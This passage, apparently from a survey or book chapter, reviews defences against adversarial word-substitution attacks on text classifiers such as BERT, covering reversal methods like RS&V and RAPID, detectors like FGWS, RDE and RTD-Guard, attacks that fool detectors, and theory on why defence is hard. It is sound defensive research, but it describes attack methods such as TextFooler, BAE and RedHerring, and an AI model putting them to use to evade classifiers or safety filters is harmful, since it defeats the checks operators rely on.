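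The same edit spoils an honest review such as "A warm film, flat in places and slow". Its total is −0.4, so the classifier correctly labels it negative, and "measured" raises the total to +0.4. This review is closer to the boundary than the attacked one, so a defender cannot separate the two by how easily their labels change. (Counter-Attack, a method that measures this distance for each input, comes up in "What theory says about the difficulty of attack and defence".)

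### Why a small change can be enough

The reasoning is easier to state for images, because a program can change a pixel by any amount. Let x be the original image, f the classifier's label and δ* the smallest change that makes the label wrong. Morimoto and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Since δ* is the smallest such change, reducing it slightly brings back the right label. In symbols, f(x + (1 − μ)δ*) = f(x) for some μ just above zero.
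2. The defender receives x + δ* and looks for the smallest further change that alters the label. The change −μδ* does this, and it is tiny.
3. The defender knows neither x nor δ*, but can calculate which direction lowers the score of the current class. If only two classes have substantial scores and the classifier is close to linear in that region, this is the direction of −δ*.

The third step works because the shortest way across a straight boundary is at right angles to it, from either side. The direction does not have to be exact, as long as it leads back into the original class.

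The simplest version of the program calculates the direction once, from the classifier's weights, and takes up to 1,000 small steps along it. Two other versions recalculate the direction as they go.

The researchers tested all three on handwritten digits, small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They used seven attacks that aimed for any wrong label. For each combination of attack and image collection, they took 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so the program never had to detect whether an image was adversarial. It recovered the original label for between 91.1% and 100% of the images. In a similar test with ten spoken commands, it recovered the original label for at least 97.9% of attacked recordings.

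The lowest rate came from LocalSearch, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time and isn't designed to end near the boundary. On CIFAR-10, it changed each image by 5.76 on average, measured as the length of the vector of pixel changes, while the correction had a length of only 0.035. The correction was also nearly perpendicular to the attacker's change. Its cosine similarity to a perfect reversal was 0.001, where an exact match would score 1. The program recovered 91% of the labels while leaving nearly all of the attacker's change in place, much as "measured" did in the toy review.

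### Tasks with more than two classes

With more than two classes, an edit that moves a text out of the wrong class may not move it into the right one. Suppose a news classifier gives an attacked business story scores of 2.1 for "world", 1.9 for "science" and 1.4 for "business". An edit that lowers only the "world" score, to 1.8, changes the label to "science". The defender's program stops there, even though the new label is also wrong.

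Attacks that aim for any wrong label often leave the right class in second place, so this problem rarely appears with them. A targeted attack can avoid leaving it there. Morimoto and colleagues tested attacks that aimed for the class the classifier ranked second, third, fourth or fifth for the original image, where the right class ranked first. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 labels that the simplest version of the program recovered.

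| Attack | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Average change, fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, searches for the smallest change | 99.7 | 94.5 | 91.5 | 87.7 | 0.27 |
| JSMA, changes the most influential pixels | 99.3 | 89.6 | 82.6 | 76.7 | 1.06 |
| FGSM, takes one step in a fixed direction | 95.7 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 12.2 | 9.18 |

Picking one of the nine other classes at random would be right 11% of the time, so in the last case the program did barely better than guessing. FGSM pushed those images far from where they started. The researchers plotted some of the failures and found that a third class lay between the wrong class and the right one, or that the correction had moved toward the wrong neighbouring class.

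A much simpler defence would leave the image unchanged and report the classifier's second choice. It would also need to know that an attack had succeeded, and it would probably recover many of the same labels. Morimoto and colleagues compare their program with image filters and other repair methods but not with this rule, so it is hard to say how much the editing contributes.

### Adding a detector

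In another experiment, the program corrected only the images that a detector had flagged. If the detector flags a correctly labelled clean image by mistake, the program keeps changing the image until the label is wrong. Accuracy on clean images therefore equalled the share that the detector recognised as clean, which ranged from 82.7% to 96.4%.

On CIFAR-10, the most cautious detector gave 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 74.5% on attacked ones. It caught 77.5% of the attacks, and the program corrected about 96% of those it caught. A more sensitive detector gave 85.7% on clean images and 90.4% on attacked ones. If the classifier alone would label every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, the break-even formula from "Repairing a text with a fixed number of edits" applies directly. Successful attacks would have to make up more than 4.6% of all images for the cautious detector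 to be worth using, and more than 13.7% for the sensitive one. ("Deciding whether a text has been attacked" discusses how detectors work on text.)

### Random synonyms and a vote

A program cannot move a word slightly in a chosen direction, so the text versions of this idea swap whole words. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, propose a method known as RS&V:

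1. Record the label that the classifier gives the text as received.
2. Make 25 copies. In each, choose 60% of the words at random (80% for long film reviews), skipping the most common ones, and replace them with random synonyms.
3. Add up the classifier's raw scores for the 25 copies and find the class with the highest total.
4. If that class matches the label from step 1, treat the text as unaltered. Otherwise flag the text as adversarial and report the new class.

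The method assumes that an attacker's substitutions work together and that random synonyms break up the combination. In one of the researchers' examples, a news item about a flaw in tabbed browsing, the attack changed the classifier's prediction from a confident "science and technology" to "world" with 54.2% confidence. None of the three repaired copies they print restores the original wording, and one replaces "puts" with "blue", so that a security flaw "blue users at risk". The combined scores still gave the right topic with 93.6% confidence.

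The table gives the accuracy of a BERT classifier in percent. Yahoo! Answers is a collection of questions and answers on ten topics.

| Texts | Clean, BERT alone | Clean, RS&V | TextFooler, BERT alone | TextFooler, RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.9 | 94.6 | 61.3 | 92.5 |
| IMDb | 91.9 | 92.1 | 9.5 | 89.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 76.7 | 75.8 | 17.9 | 71.6 |

These are large gains at almost no cost on clean text. However, the attacks targeted the undefended classifier, and the AG News attack was probably a weak one, since TextFooler reduced BERT to below 20% on that collection in several other experiments. In a smaller test on AG News with an older network, Wang and colleagues let TextFooler query the defended system, and accuracy stayed at 85.0%. ("When the attacker can query the defended system" covers what such tests can establish.)

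RS&V uses the classifier's original prediction only to determine whether it flags a text. Its final answer is always the result of the vote, even when the vote disagrees with that prediction. The method also has no stopping rule, because every text gets 25 copies with the same share of words replaced.

Morimoto and colleagues' image experiments suggest how many fewer labels a defence recovers when it makes a fixed amount of edits. They built an image version of RS&V that adds random noise to 25 copies and takes a majority vote. With the best of five noise levels on CIFAR-10, it recovered 81.8% of the labels after the CW attack and 17.0% after LocalSearch, while their own program recovered 100% and 91.1%. With ten times as much noise, the vote recovered only 14.9% after CW. However, their program chooses a direction as well as when to stop, so the fixed amount may not explain the whole difference,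 and random noise is only a rough equivalent of random synonyms.

### Attacking the flagged text again

RAPID, which Yang and Li (2023), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, developed for text, does use the stopping rule. The developer first attacks the training texts with three programs, PWWS, TextFooler and BAE (which takes its substitutes from BERT's guesses). One network then learns to classify ordinary texts, to classify attacked texts and to tell the two kinds apart. When a new text arrives, RAPID works as follows:

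1. If the network does not flag the text as adversarial, report its label.
2. If it does, run PWWS on the text as though the current label were the true one, until the label changes.
3. Produce three repaired versions in this way, and report the label of the version whose internal representation is most similar to the others.

One text in the demonstration is a sentence from a favourable film review. The attack had replaced four of its words, including "knows", which became "screw". RAPID changed "screw" to "bang" and left the other three replacements alone. The result made no more sense than the attacked sentence, but the classifier labelled it correctly.

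The table shows results for BERT under TextFooler, in percent. The attacks targeted the classifier without the repair step.

| Texts | Classes | Clean accuracy | Attacked, no repair | Attacked, repaired | Attacks detected | Right label once detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 91.7 | 16.2 | 89.7 | 94.0 | 99.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2 | 94.2 | 21.8 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 99.99 |
| AG News | 4 | 94.3 | 50.5 | 92.1 | 90.3 | 96.8 |
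| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | 76.5 | 13.6 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 93.5 |

The results in the last column look strongest for SST-2 and Amazon, but they are least meaningful there. Reversing the label of every detected attack would score 100% on both datasets, so the detector is the only useful part of the defense.

The 93.5% on Yahoo! Answers is better evidence for the method, because there were nine other labels to choose from. It suggests that the right topic was usually just across the decision boundary. Training the network to classify attacked texts accounts for some of this result, since the figure fell to 78.4% when Yang and Li left that training out. RAPID would therefore help less on tasks with many classes if the operator cannot retrain the classifier.

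The detection rates and repaired accuracies are not quite consistent. On Amazon reviews, detecting 93.9% of the successful attacks and correcting nearly all of them should restore accuracy to about 90%, but Yang and Li report 94.0%. The repaired accuracies for the other collections are also a few points higher than the detection rates imply.

Under the same attack, they measured 82.5% for RS&V on AG News but only 39.7% on SST-2, where the texts are single sentences. The AG News figure is ten points below the one Wang and colleagues reported, and their BERT classifier was also easier to attack.

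The table shows the classifier's clean accuracies without the repair step. Yang and Li put the detector's false alarms at about 2% of ordinary texts. With two classes, a successful repair reverses the label of each falsely flagged text. If false alarms are equally likely for texts that the classifier gets right and wrong, accuracy on clean SST-2 sentences would drop from 91.7% to about 90.0%. By the break-even formula, the repair would prevent more mistakes than it caused only if attackers wrote more than about 2.2% of the sentences.

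RAPID saves time by leaving most texts unrepaired. Classifying an SST-2 sentence took 0.006 seconds, while repairing one took almost 0.6 seconds, roughly a hundred times as long.

It did less well on attacks written by ChatGPT, which were unlike those it was trained on. Out of 100 such texts per collection, it corrected 74 on SST-2, 82 on Amazon, 72 on AG News and 61 on Yahoo! Answers. SST-2 and Amazon have only two classes, so changing a wrong label always corrects it. The failures on those two collections therefore probably came mostly from attacks that the detector missed.

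### Attackers who continue past the first wrong label

The toy attacker who continued until the classifier was 90% confident left the review at −2.4, with "sluggish" (−1.5) in place of "slow". Replacing "sluggish" with "measured" raises the total only to −0.8, but a defender who also changes "cosy" back to "warm" raises it to +0.4, and the classifier then labels the review correctly.

When there are two classes and the flag is reliable, the extra edits delay the defender but do not change the result, as long as enough useful replacements remain. A method with a fixed amount of editing, such as RS&V, cannot respond by editing more. Yin and colleagues found that the flag also becomes less reliable against extended attacks.

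Having many classes also helps the attacker, because the further a text is from its original class, the more likely the defender is to enter a third class on the way back. This happened with the images that FGSM had pushed furthest. Yin and colleagues studied only whether detectors could find texts pushed far from their original class. RS&V and RAPID were tested on standard attacks, which have no confidence target, so it is unknown how well either method repairs texts from attacks extended to reach high confidence.

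### When the classifier's new label is right

The stopping rule also fails when the attacker's substitutions have changed the true label, because the classifier's new answer is then right. In an example from Yin and colleagues, BAE changed a film's "bright sheen" to "bad sheen". An experiment that compares the result with the original label would count a return to "positive" as a successful repair.

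They also asked people to relabel attacked sentences and reviews. Among the TextFooler attacks that their own detector caught, people chose the opposite sentiment for 12.9% of SST-2 sentences and 21.1% of Yelp reviews. If the SST-2 attacks that RAPID detected were similar, a human reader would agree with its corrected labels about 87% of the time, compared with the reported 99.9%.

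## Deciding whether a text has been attacked

With two classes, a defender who knows that an attack has succeeded can correct the classifier's label by reversing it. If a review is wrongly labelled "negative", its true label must be "positive". Conversely, anyone who knows the true label can tell whether the classifier got it wrong. Finding the errors is therefore the same task as finding the true labels.

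This doesn't work with more than two classes. If the defender knows that "world" is the wrong topic for an AG News item, three topics remain, and a random guess among them would be right a third of the time. On Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics, the guess would be right one time in nine. The defender then needs another way to choose, such as the edits in "Using the classifier's own prediction in place of the true label".

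Even with two classes, the defender needs to know whether the classifier is wrong, but most detectors look for signs that somebody altered the text. If the toy attacker gives up after replacing "brilliant" with "brainy", the review has been altered but is still correctly labeled "positive". A defender who reversed the label because of the alteration would introduce the error the attacker was trying to cause.

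### What to do with a flagged text

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 texts in two classes. Attackers have altered 20 of them so that the classifier mislabels them, and it labels the other 980 correctly, so its accuracy is 98%. A detector catches 90% of the attacked texts and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. It flags 18 attacked texts and 49 ordinary ones, so only about 27% of its flags are correct.

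| Response to a flag | Labels reported | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 98.0% |
| Reverse the label | 1,000 | 949 | 51 | 94.9% |
| Withhold the text | 933 | 931 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Ask a person, who is always right | 1,000 | 998 | 2 | 99.8% |

Reversal makes things worse because it corrects 18 labels and spoils 49. Let a be the share of texts under successful attack, t the share of attacks the detector catches and u the share of ordinary texts it flags. By the break-even formula for fixed edits, with u as the cost and t as the gain, reversal pays only if a is greater than

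u / (t + u).

Here that is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If attacks stay at 2%, the detector would have to keep its false alarms below 1.8%.

Human review makes much better use of the same detector. The reviewer reads 67 texts and finds 18 attacks, whereas 67 texts picked at random would contain one or two. Withholding needs no reviewer, but it also withholds 49 genuine texts, a harm that the accuracy column leaves out. If withholding an attacked text does no harm, the operator gains as long as each wrongly withheld text does less than 18/49, or 37%, of the harm of a missed attack. That may be true for a site that averages thousands of reviews, but it is unlikely to be true for a mail provider that would lose 49 genuine messages. Both responses also work with any number of classes.

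Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, argue that a company using reviews to learn what its customers think should discard flagged texts, because an attacker's review is not evidence of customer opinion even if the classifier labels it correctly. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, see the main weakness of detection alone as its failure to provide a correct label, and they add a correction step after their detector. The better approach depends on whether the operator needs a label for every text.

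### Signals that do not require the true label

FGWS, the word-frequency method, looks for rare words. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* reports that when PWWS attacked IMDb reviews, the words it replaced typically appeared about 1,000 times in the training reviews. The substitutes typically appeared about 150 times, excluding those that never appeared there. FGWS replaces each rare word with its most common near-synonym and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its current label drops by more than a threshold. In one example, PWWS replaced "smart sweet" with "impertinent odoriferous" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier labeled the text negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS happened to restore both original words, and the classifier returned to "positive" with 99.9% confidence.

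If FGWS treats "brainy" and "cosy" as rare in the toy example and replaces them with "brilliant" and "warm", confidence in "negative" drops from 62% to 11% for the attacked review. It drops from 75% to 43% for the unaltered one, "A brainy film, flat in places and slow". A threshold of 40 points flags only the attacked review, but a threshold of 30 flags both. The researchers chose the threshold so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of unaltered texts in a validation set. This method does not require the true label of any incoming text.

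RDE, which Yoo and colleagues developed, examines the 768 numbers that BERT computes from a text just before choosing a label. It works as follows:

1. Compute these numbers for a sample of the training texts and compress each set to 100.
2. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class, leaving out the most unusual texts so that they do not distort it.
3. Compress the numbers for a new text in the same way, and flag the text if they are unlikely under the distribution for the class the classifier predicts.

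If z is the compressed list for the new text, and μ and Σ are the centre and spread of the predicted class, the likelihood falls as

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

rises. This is a squared distance measured in units of the class's own spread. With a single number, a centre of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a text at 16 is three standard deviations out and scores 9. RDE thus compares a positive review that an attacker has pushed into "negative" with ordinary negative reviews, which it often resembles poorly. The method needs the classifier's internals and training texts, but no examples of attacks.

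RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, doesn't need access to the classifier's internals or examples of attacks. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced. RTD-Guard hides the five words that ELECTRA rates as most likely to have been replaced, and compares the classifier's confidence in its original label before and after. By default, it flags the text if the confidence changes by more than about 30 points. This takes two queries to the classifier per text.

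Zhu and colleagues explain that ranking words by their effect on the classifier, as TextFooler does, works less well for a defender. The attacker measures each word's importance for the true label, but the defender can only measure its importance for the label the classifier now gives, which is wrong after a successful attack. The ranking also causes false alarms, because the most important words in an ordinary text carry its meaning, and hiding them changes the prediction. By contrast, the words that look most out of place in an ordinary text are more often names and rare terms.

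The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on BERT that each detector catches when it flags 10% of ordinary texts. The SST-2 figures come from Yoo and colleagues. The others come from Zhu and colleagues, who used the same benchmark but left out SST-2.

| Texts | Attack | FGWS | RDE | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 82.4 | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| | PWWS | 91.0 | 89.7 | 98.1 |
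| | BAE | 65.0 | 89.6 | 98.1 |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 84.6 | 96.6 | 98.5 |
| | PWWS | 88.2 | 88.2 | 98.1 |
| | BAE | 62.1 | 93.1 | 98.0 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 60.8 | 66.1 | – |
| | PWWS | 79.9 | 54.3 | – |
| | BAE | 34.7 | 48.0 | – |

FGWS does worst against BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions and so relies less on rare words. Both older detectors miss many attacks on the short SST-2 sentences. I expect RTD-Guard to have some trouble there too, since hiding five words removes about half of a nine-word sentence. Even if RTD-Guard detects 98% of attacks, with 10% false alarms, reversing the labels of flagged texts would be justified only if attacks made up more than 9.3% of all texts.

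FGWS and RDE work better against extended attacks than the simple test of the classifier's uncertainty, which missed most of those run by Yin and colleagues. Yoo and colleagues also continued attacks until the classifier was 90% confident in the wrong label. They measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random ordinary one (guessing gives 0.5). On IMDb reviews attacked with TextFooler, RDE's AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.947 for BERT and from 0.986 to 0.929 for RoBERTa, a similar classifier. FGWS's AUC rose slightly, probably because the extra edits left more rare words to find. Extending the attacks also raised the average number of queries on RoBERTa from 625 to 786.

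### Test sets with too many attacks

Most of these results come from test sets in which about half the texts are attacks. Yoo and colleagues also tried a less balanced set, using a stricter version of TextFooler that keeps closer to the original meaning and succeeds on only 11% of IMDb reviews. With roughly nine ordinary reviews for each attacked one, RDE's F1 score fell from 95.0 to 73.7, while its AUC stayed at about 0.99. The detector still judged individual reviews as well as before, but F1 depends on the share of flags that are correct, and that share falls when attacks are rarer.

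At the 2% rate in the example above, the fall would be much larger. Out of 1,000 texts, a detector with RDE's 98.8% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate would flag about 20 attacked texts and 98 ordinary ones, for an F1 of about 29. AUC would not show this fall, because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

The usual test sets also leave out failed attacks. At a success rate of 11%, an attacker fails about eight times for every success, and some of the failed texts are almost identical to the originals. When Yoo and colleagues added failed attempts to the attacked group, detection became much worse for the subtler attacks. This matters to a company that wants to discard everything an attacker wrote, but an operator who only wants correct labels should prefer a detector that ignores failed attacks, because they didn't change the classifier's label.

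### Thresholds on unfamiliar texts

Khan and P tested six checks that don't need the true label on their further-trained version of Laya, the model that chooses between named options. One check deletes every option name from the text and measures how far the answer shifts. Another lists the options in reverse order to see whether the answer changes. A third removes one sentence at a time, and the other three use only the model's probabilities.

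The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of ordinary items on familiar tasks, then applied it to a new set of options and to texts in other languages. The table gives the AUC against two held-out groups of attacks and the false alarms on the unfamiliar items.

| Check | AUC, sentence attacks | AUC, character edits and neutral filler | False alarms, intended 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete option names | 0.95 | 0.46 | 8% |
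| Reverse the option order | 0.74 | 0.83 | 18% |
| Remove one sentence at a time | 0.71 | 0.66 | 14% |
| Low top probability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 15% |

Deleting option names is a good check for inserted sentences because those sentences usually have to name the attacker's option. The check is no better than guessing for character edits, which contain no such names. An operator could run several checks together, but each would add its own false alarms.

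Khan and P also tested withholding on a mixed stream of ordinary items and held-out attacks, where the model answered 67.7% correctly. When they withheld the 20% of items that looked most suspicious after deleting option names, accuracy on the rest rose to 79.5%. For every 1,000 items, that withholds about 159 wrong answers and 41 right ones. The stream contained far more attacks than most operators would see, so right answers would normally make up a much larger share of those withheld.

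The drift in false alarms also makes it harder to choose between reversing and withholding, which depends on the attack rate. In principle an operator can estimate that rate without any true labels. If the detector flags a share r of all texts, then r = a × t + (1 − a) × u, and so

a = (r − u) / (t − u).

In the example with 1,000 texts, r is 6.7%, so the estimated attack rate is (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 2%, which is correct. Suppose the false alarm rate has drifted to 8% but the operator still believes it is 5%. The detector then flags 9.6% of the texts, and the estimated attack rate rises to 5.5%. Reversal appears to improve accuracy at that rate, but it would lower accuracy from 98% to 92%.

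Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, count a defence as successful if it answers most of an attacker's batch of inputs correctly or flags them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs. They prove that every classification task learnable within their limits on computation has either such a defence or a single attack that beats every defender. In both cases the winning side needs roughly the square of the other side's computing power. A change in the flag rate would warn an operator that attacks are arriving but would not identify the attacked texts.

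### Attacks on the detector

Attackers can also try to cause false alarms. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, altered texts so that the detector flagged them while the classifier still labelled them correctly. Detection accuracy fell by 20 to 71 points on average, depending on the detector and the collection, and it fell most for FGWS. Three people who saw each text with both programs' outputs agreed with the detector on 41% of these texts, compared with 87% of unaltered ones. Reviewers who see many such flags may start to ignore the real ones.

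The damage would be greater if the operator automatically reversed flagged labels, because each false alarm on a correctly labelled text would produce a wrong label. The attacker would then no longer have to fool the classifier.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as classification

Researchers working on images turned to detection partly because it looked easier than labelling adversarial inputs correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten proposed detection methods and found that many missed attacks even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Tramèr then proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that a sufficiently reliable detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

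In the proof, a detector either gives an input a label or rejects it. Let x be an original input with true label y. The detector is robust at x up to a distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either answers y or rejects. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the received input x′. If it gives a label, report that label.
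2. If it rejects x′, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and report its label.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x′. The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. The search may find another accepted input z first, but z is also within ε/2 of x′. By the triangle inequality, z is at most ε from x, where the detector gives only correct labels or rejections, so the reported label is y. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

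The construction requires a search that is intractable for a neural network with thousands of continuous inputs. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A converse theorem shows how to build a detector for distance ε from a classifier that is robust at ε/2, also using a computationally demanding search.

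Tramèr used the first result to check claims about 14 published image detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a slow classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. The most likely explanation for these gaps is that most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks.

### What carries over to word edits

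The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different words. A detector robust to four changed words therefore yields a classifier robust to two, which would be enough for the attacked toy review.

When an attack substitutes words, the search is finite and sometimes feasible. A 40-word news item with 50 candidates per word has about 2 million texts within two substitutions and about 570 billion within four. The candidate lists must also let the detector reverse each substitution, so if "brainy" replaced "brilliant", the list for "brainy" must contain "brilliant". A synonym of a synonym may not be a synonym of the original word, so the detector must also handle texts that the attacker would not have been allowed to write.

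If the limit is a similarity score, the angle between the two text vectors can serve as the distance. The common threshold of 0.84 corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees. Halving that angle to about 16 degrees raises the required similarity to 0.96, which leaves the attacker much less room to change the text.

Counting changed words ignores whether the meaning has changed. Changing four words in a ten-word review can turn praise into criticism, which changes its correct label. A detector that accepts both versions with their correct labels cannot be robust on either one up to a distance of four words, because each is within four changes of the other. Tramèr found a similar flaw in the claims for a detector of altered handwritten digits, whose stated range was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of another class. For text, the definition of robustness makes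 sense only if it is limited to edits that keep the true label, and no program can identify those edits reliably.

FGWS, RDE and RTD-Guard do not meet the theorem's condition. The theorem requires success against every change within the distance, but their detection rates were measured against particular attack programs, mostly aimed at a classifier without a detector. Tramèr's rough conversion shows how much stronger the theorem's requirement is. For RTD-Guard on AG News under TextFooler, it starts from 100% and subtracts 10% for false alarms, 2.5% for missed attacks and 7.5% for ordinary errors, leaving 80%. If the same rates held for all attacks of that size, a very slow classifier would exist with at least 80% accuracy against every attack half as large. DiffuseDef reached 84.5% on AG News, but only against TextFooler.

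The theorem also does not justify reversing the label of a rejected text when there are only two classes. Tramèr's detector may reject an altered text that the classifier would have labelled correctly, so a rejection does not show that the label is wrong, and the defender still needs the search to recover the correct label.

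## What theory says about the difficulty of attack and defence

If T repairs a text and f labels the result, then the combination g(x′) = f(T(x′)) is itself a classifier, however many copies, votes or rewrites T involves, so no test-time defence can do better under attack than the best possible robust classifier.

Conversely, a robust classifier can be turned into a test-time defence. A filter that sorts attacked reviews correctly could replace every favourable one with "A brilliant film" and every unfavourable one with a stock complaint, which the classifier behind it would label correctly. If computing time doesn't matter, the best test-time defence makes as few mistakes as the best robust classifier.

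### When two originals lead to the same text

No defender can avoid every mistake. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are unaltered texts with different true labels, y₁ and y₂, and an attacker can turn either of them into the same text z by changing at most k words. The defender receives z in both cases, so it cannot tell whether the correct label is y₁ or y₂.

- If the defender always answers y₁, the answer is wrong when the original was x₂. If the defender always answers y₂, it is wrong when the original was x₁.
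- If the defender answers y₁ with probability p, the probability of answering y₂ is at most 1 − p. The two error rates are then 1 − p and at least p, which add up to at least 1.

Changing one word turns both "A brilliant film, slow in places" and "A dull film, slow in places" into the same text z, "A quiet film, slow in places". A defender who sees only z cannot tell which original it came from, so if the two originals are equally common, the defender is wrong at least half the time. The proof doesn't depend on how many words the defender may change, because even a defender who may rewrite every word has to start from z.

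If there are no such overlaps, a perfect defence exists in principle. For each received text, the defender lists every original within k changes and reports the label they all share. The defender would need a list of all possible originals with their true labels, and unlimited time.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender transmits "yes" as 11111 and "no" as 00000, the receiver can correct any two flipped digits, because no string is within two flips of both. In general, correcting k errors requires codewords that differ in at least 2k + 1 places. Engineers choose codewords that far apart, but film reviews aren't written to differ by a minimum number of words, and two with opposite meanings may differ by one adjective. The defender's task is easier than the receiver's in one respect, because only texts with different labels need to be far apart.

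Overlaps matter mostly for short texts. An attacker who may change 30% of a 44-word news item can change 13 words, so two items of that length overlap if they differ in at most 26 positions. Two unrelated news items would rarely share the other 18 words in the same positions.

### Attacks that preserve the human label

The overlap proof depends on the number of changed words, not their meaning. By definition, an adversarial text keeps the true label of the original text, so a human reader would label z as y₁ if it came from x₁ and as y₂ if it came from x₂. One text cannot have both labels, so at least one of the two changes was not a valid attack. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also excludes texts that human annotators find too ambiguous to label.

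If attacks really preserve the human label, the received text still contains the answer. The best evidence is the test in which Enhos and colleagues' five teachers gave an average of 95.6 out of 100 attacked reviews the original label, with individual totals from 91 to 98. That leaves 22 errors in 500 judgements, and the researchers report that each teacher made mistakes on different reviews. If so, a majority vote of the five would have been right on all 100. (The reported agreement between teachers, a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, is too high for that. Errors on entirely different reviews would give about 0.82, so some may have coincided.)

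The teachers could identify the sentiment of the attacked reviews even though they rated them only 3.6 out of 5 for similarity to the originals. So for long reviews, the missing label is a problem mainly because the defender's reading ability is limited. This is less clear for short reviews, where Guo and colleagues' volunteers gave the original label only 70.4% of the time.

A text can also determine its label even when no practical defender can work out that label from the text. Gluch and colleagues build such a classification task with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Each ordinary input contains a public key, an unencrypted bit (0 or 1) and an encrypted copy of that bit. The bit is the label, so a classifier can learn the task by copying the unencrypted bit.

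In one construction, the attacker encrypts one random bit and leaves another unencrypted. The true label is the encrypted bit, which the attacker knows and the defender cannot decrypt. Any defender with realistic computing power gets the label right about half the time and cannot distinguish these inputs from ordinary ones. The attacker therefore has a provable advantage solely because the defender cannot see the label. Film reviews are different because people can tell the label by reading them.

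### Why checking a repair is no easier than classifying

Checking a proposed label is not much easier than finding the true one, because a defender who could reliably check labels could find the true one by trying each class in turn. In sudoku, by contrast, checking a completed grid is much easier than solving the puzzle.

This also works for imperfect checkers. Suppose a checker for the four news topics is wrong about any given topic at most 2% of the time, even on attacked texts. All four checks are then correct at least 92% of the time, which gives the defender a classifier with at least that accuracy under attack. With two classes, the accuracy is at least 98%. Conversely, a robust classifier can check a repair by comparing the repaired text's label with its own output. Unlike Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification, this reduction doesn't need a slow search or halve the distance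 the classifier can withstand.

### The complexity of attacking and of training

Another explanation for the attacker's advantage concerns the number of possibilities each side has to rule out. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, analyse ReLU classifiers, which are neural networks built from addition, multiplication by constants and the function max(x, 0). For an input x and a maximum distance ε, they compare two questions:

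- **Attack:** is there an x′ within ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)?
- **Robust training:** are there parameters θ such that, for every x′ within ε of x, f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x)?

The attack question belongs to the class NP, which contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Here, running the classifier once is enough to check a proposed adversarial input. Marro and Lombardi show that the question is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Their proof builds a network that computes a given logical formula, so finding an attack amounts to finding values that make the formula true.

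Checking proposed parameters for a robust classifier is harder than checking a proposed attack, because it requires showing that no attack exists. Questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ (Sigma-2-P). Finding robust parameters is among the hardest problems in this class, even for a single input. Most complexity theorists believe these problems would remain hard even with a machine that solved any NP problem instantly.

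Both questions compare the classifier's answers with each other, not with the true label. This asymmetry is therefore separate from any caused by not knowing the label, and it concerns training rather than repair. Marro and Lombardi list other advantages for the attacker, such as learning from queries and concentrating on one input at a time, but note that these lack a formal treatment.

Both theorems describe the worst case. Their proofs use networks designed to encode difficult formulas, and a network trained on film reviews may be much easier to attack or to make robust. Attacking is easier in practice than the theorem might suggest, since Enhos and colleagues' attack needs about 27 queries. An attacker limited to changing two words can try every combination in a news item. Marro and Lombardi answer the objection about worst cases by arguing that "for every" questions about logical formulas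 are much harder than "is there" questions in practice too, and they conjecture that the same holds for classifiers.

### Counter-Attack

Marro and Lombardi also describe a test-time defence, Counter-Attack, that makes attacking harder than defending. It runs an attack on every input it receives. If it finds another input within ε of the received one that the classifier labels differently, it flags the received input for a person or a slower model to check. Otherwise it reports the classifier's label.

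The guarantee holds because distance is symmetric. If an attacker moved x by at most ε to x′ and changed the label, then x is an input within ε of x′ with a different label, so an exact search must flag x′. To get past the defence, the attacker has to move further than ε and find a wrongly labelled x′ for which every input within ε has the same label as x′. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such an x′ exists is as hard as robust training. Running the defence is only NP-hard.

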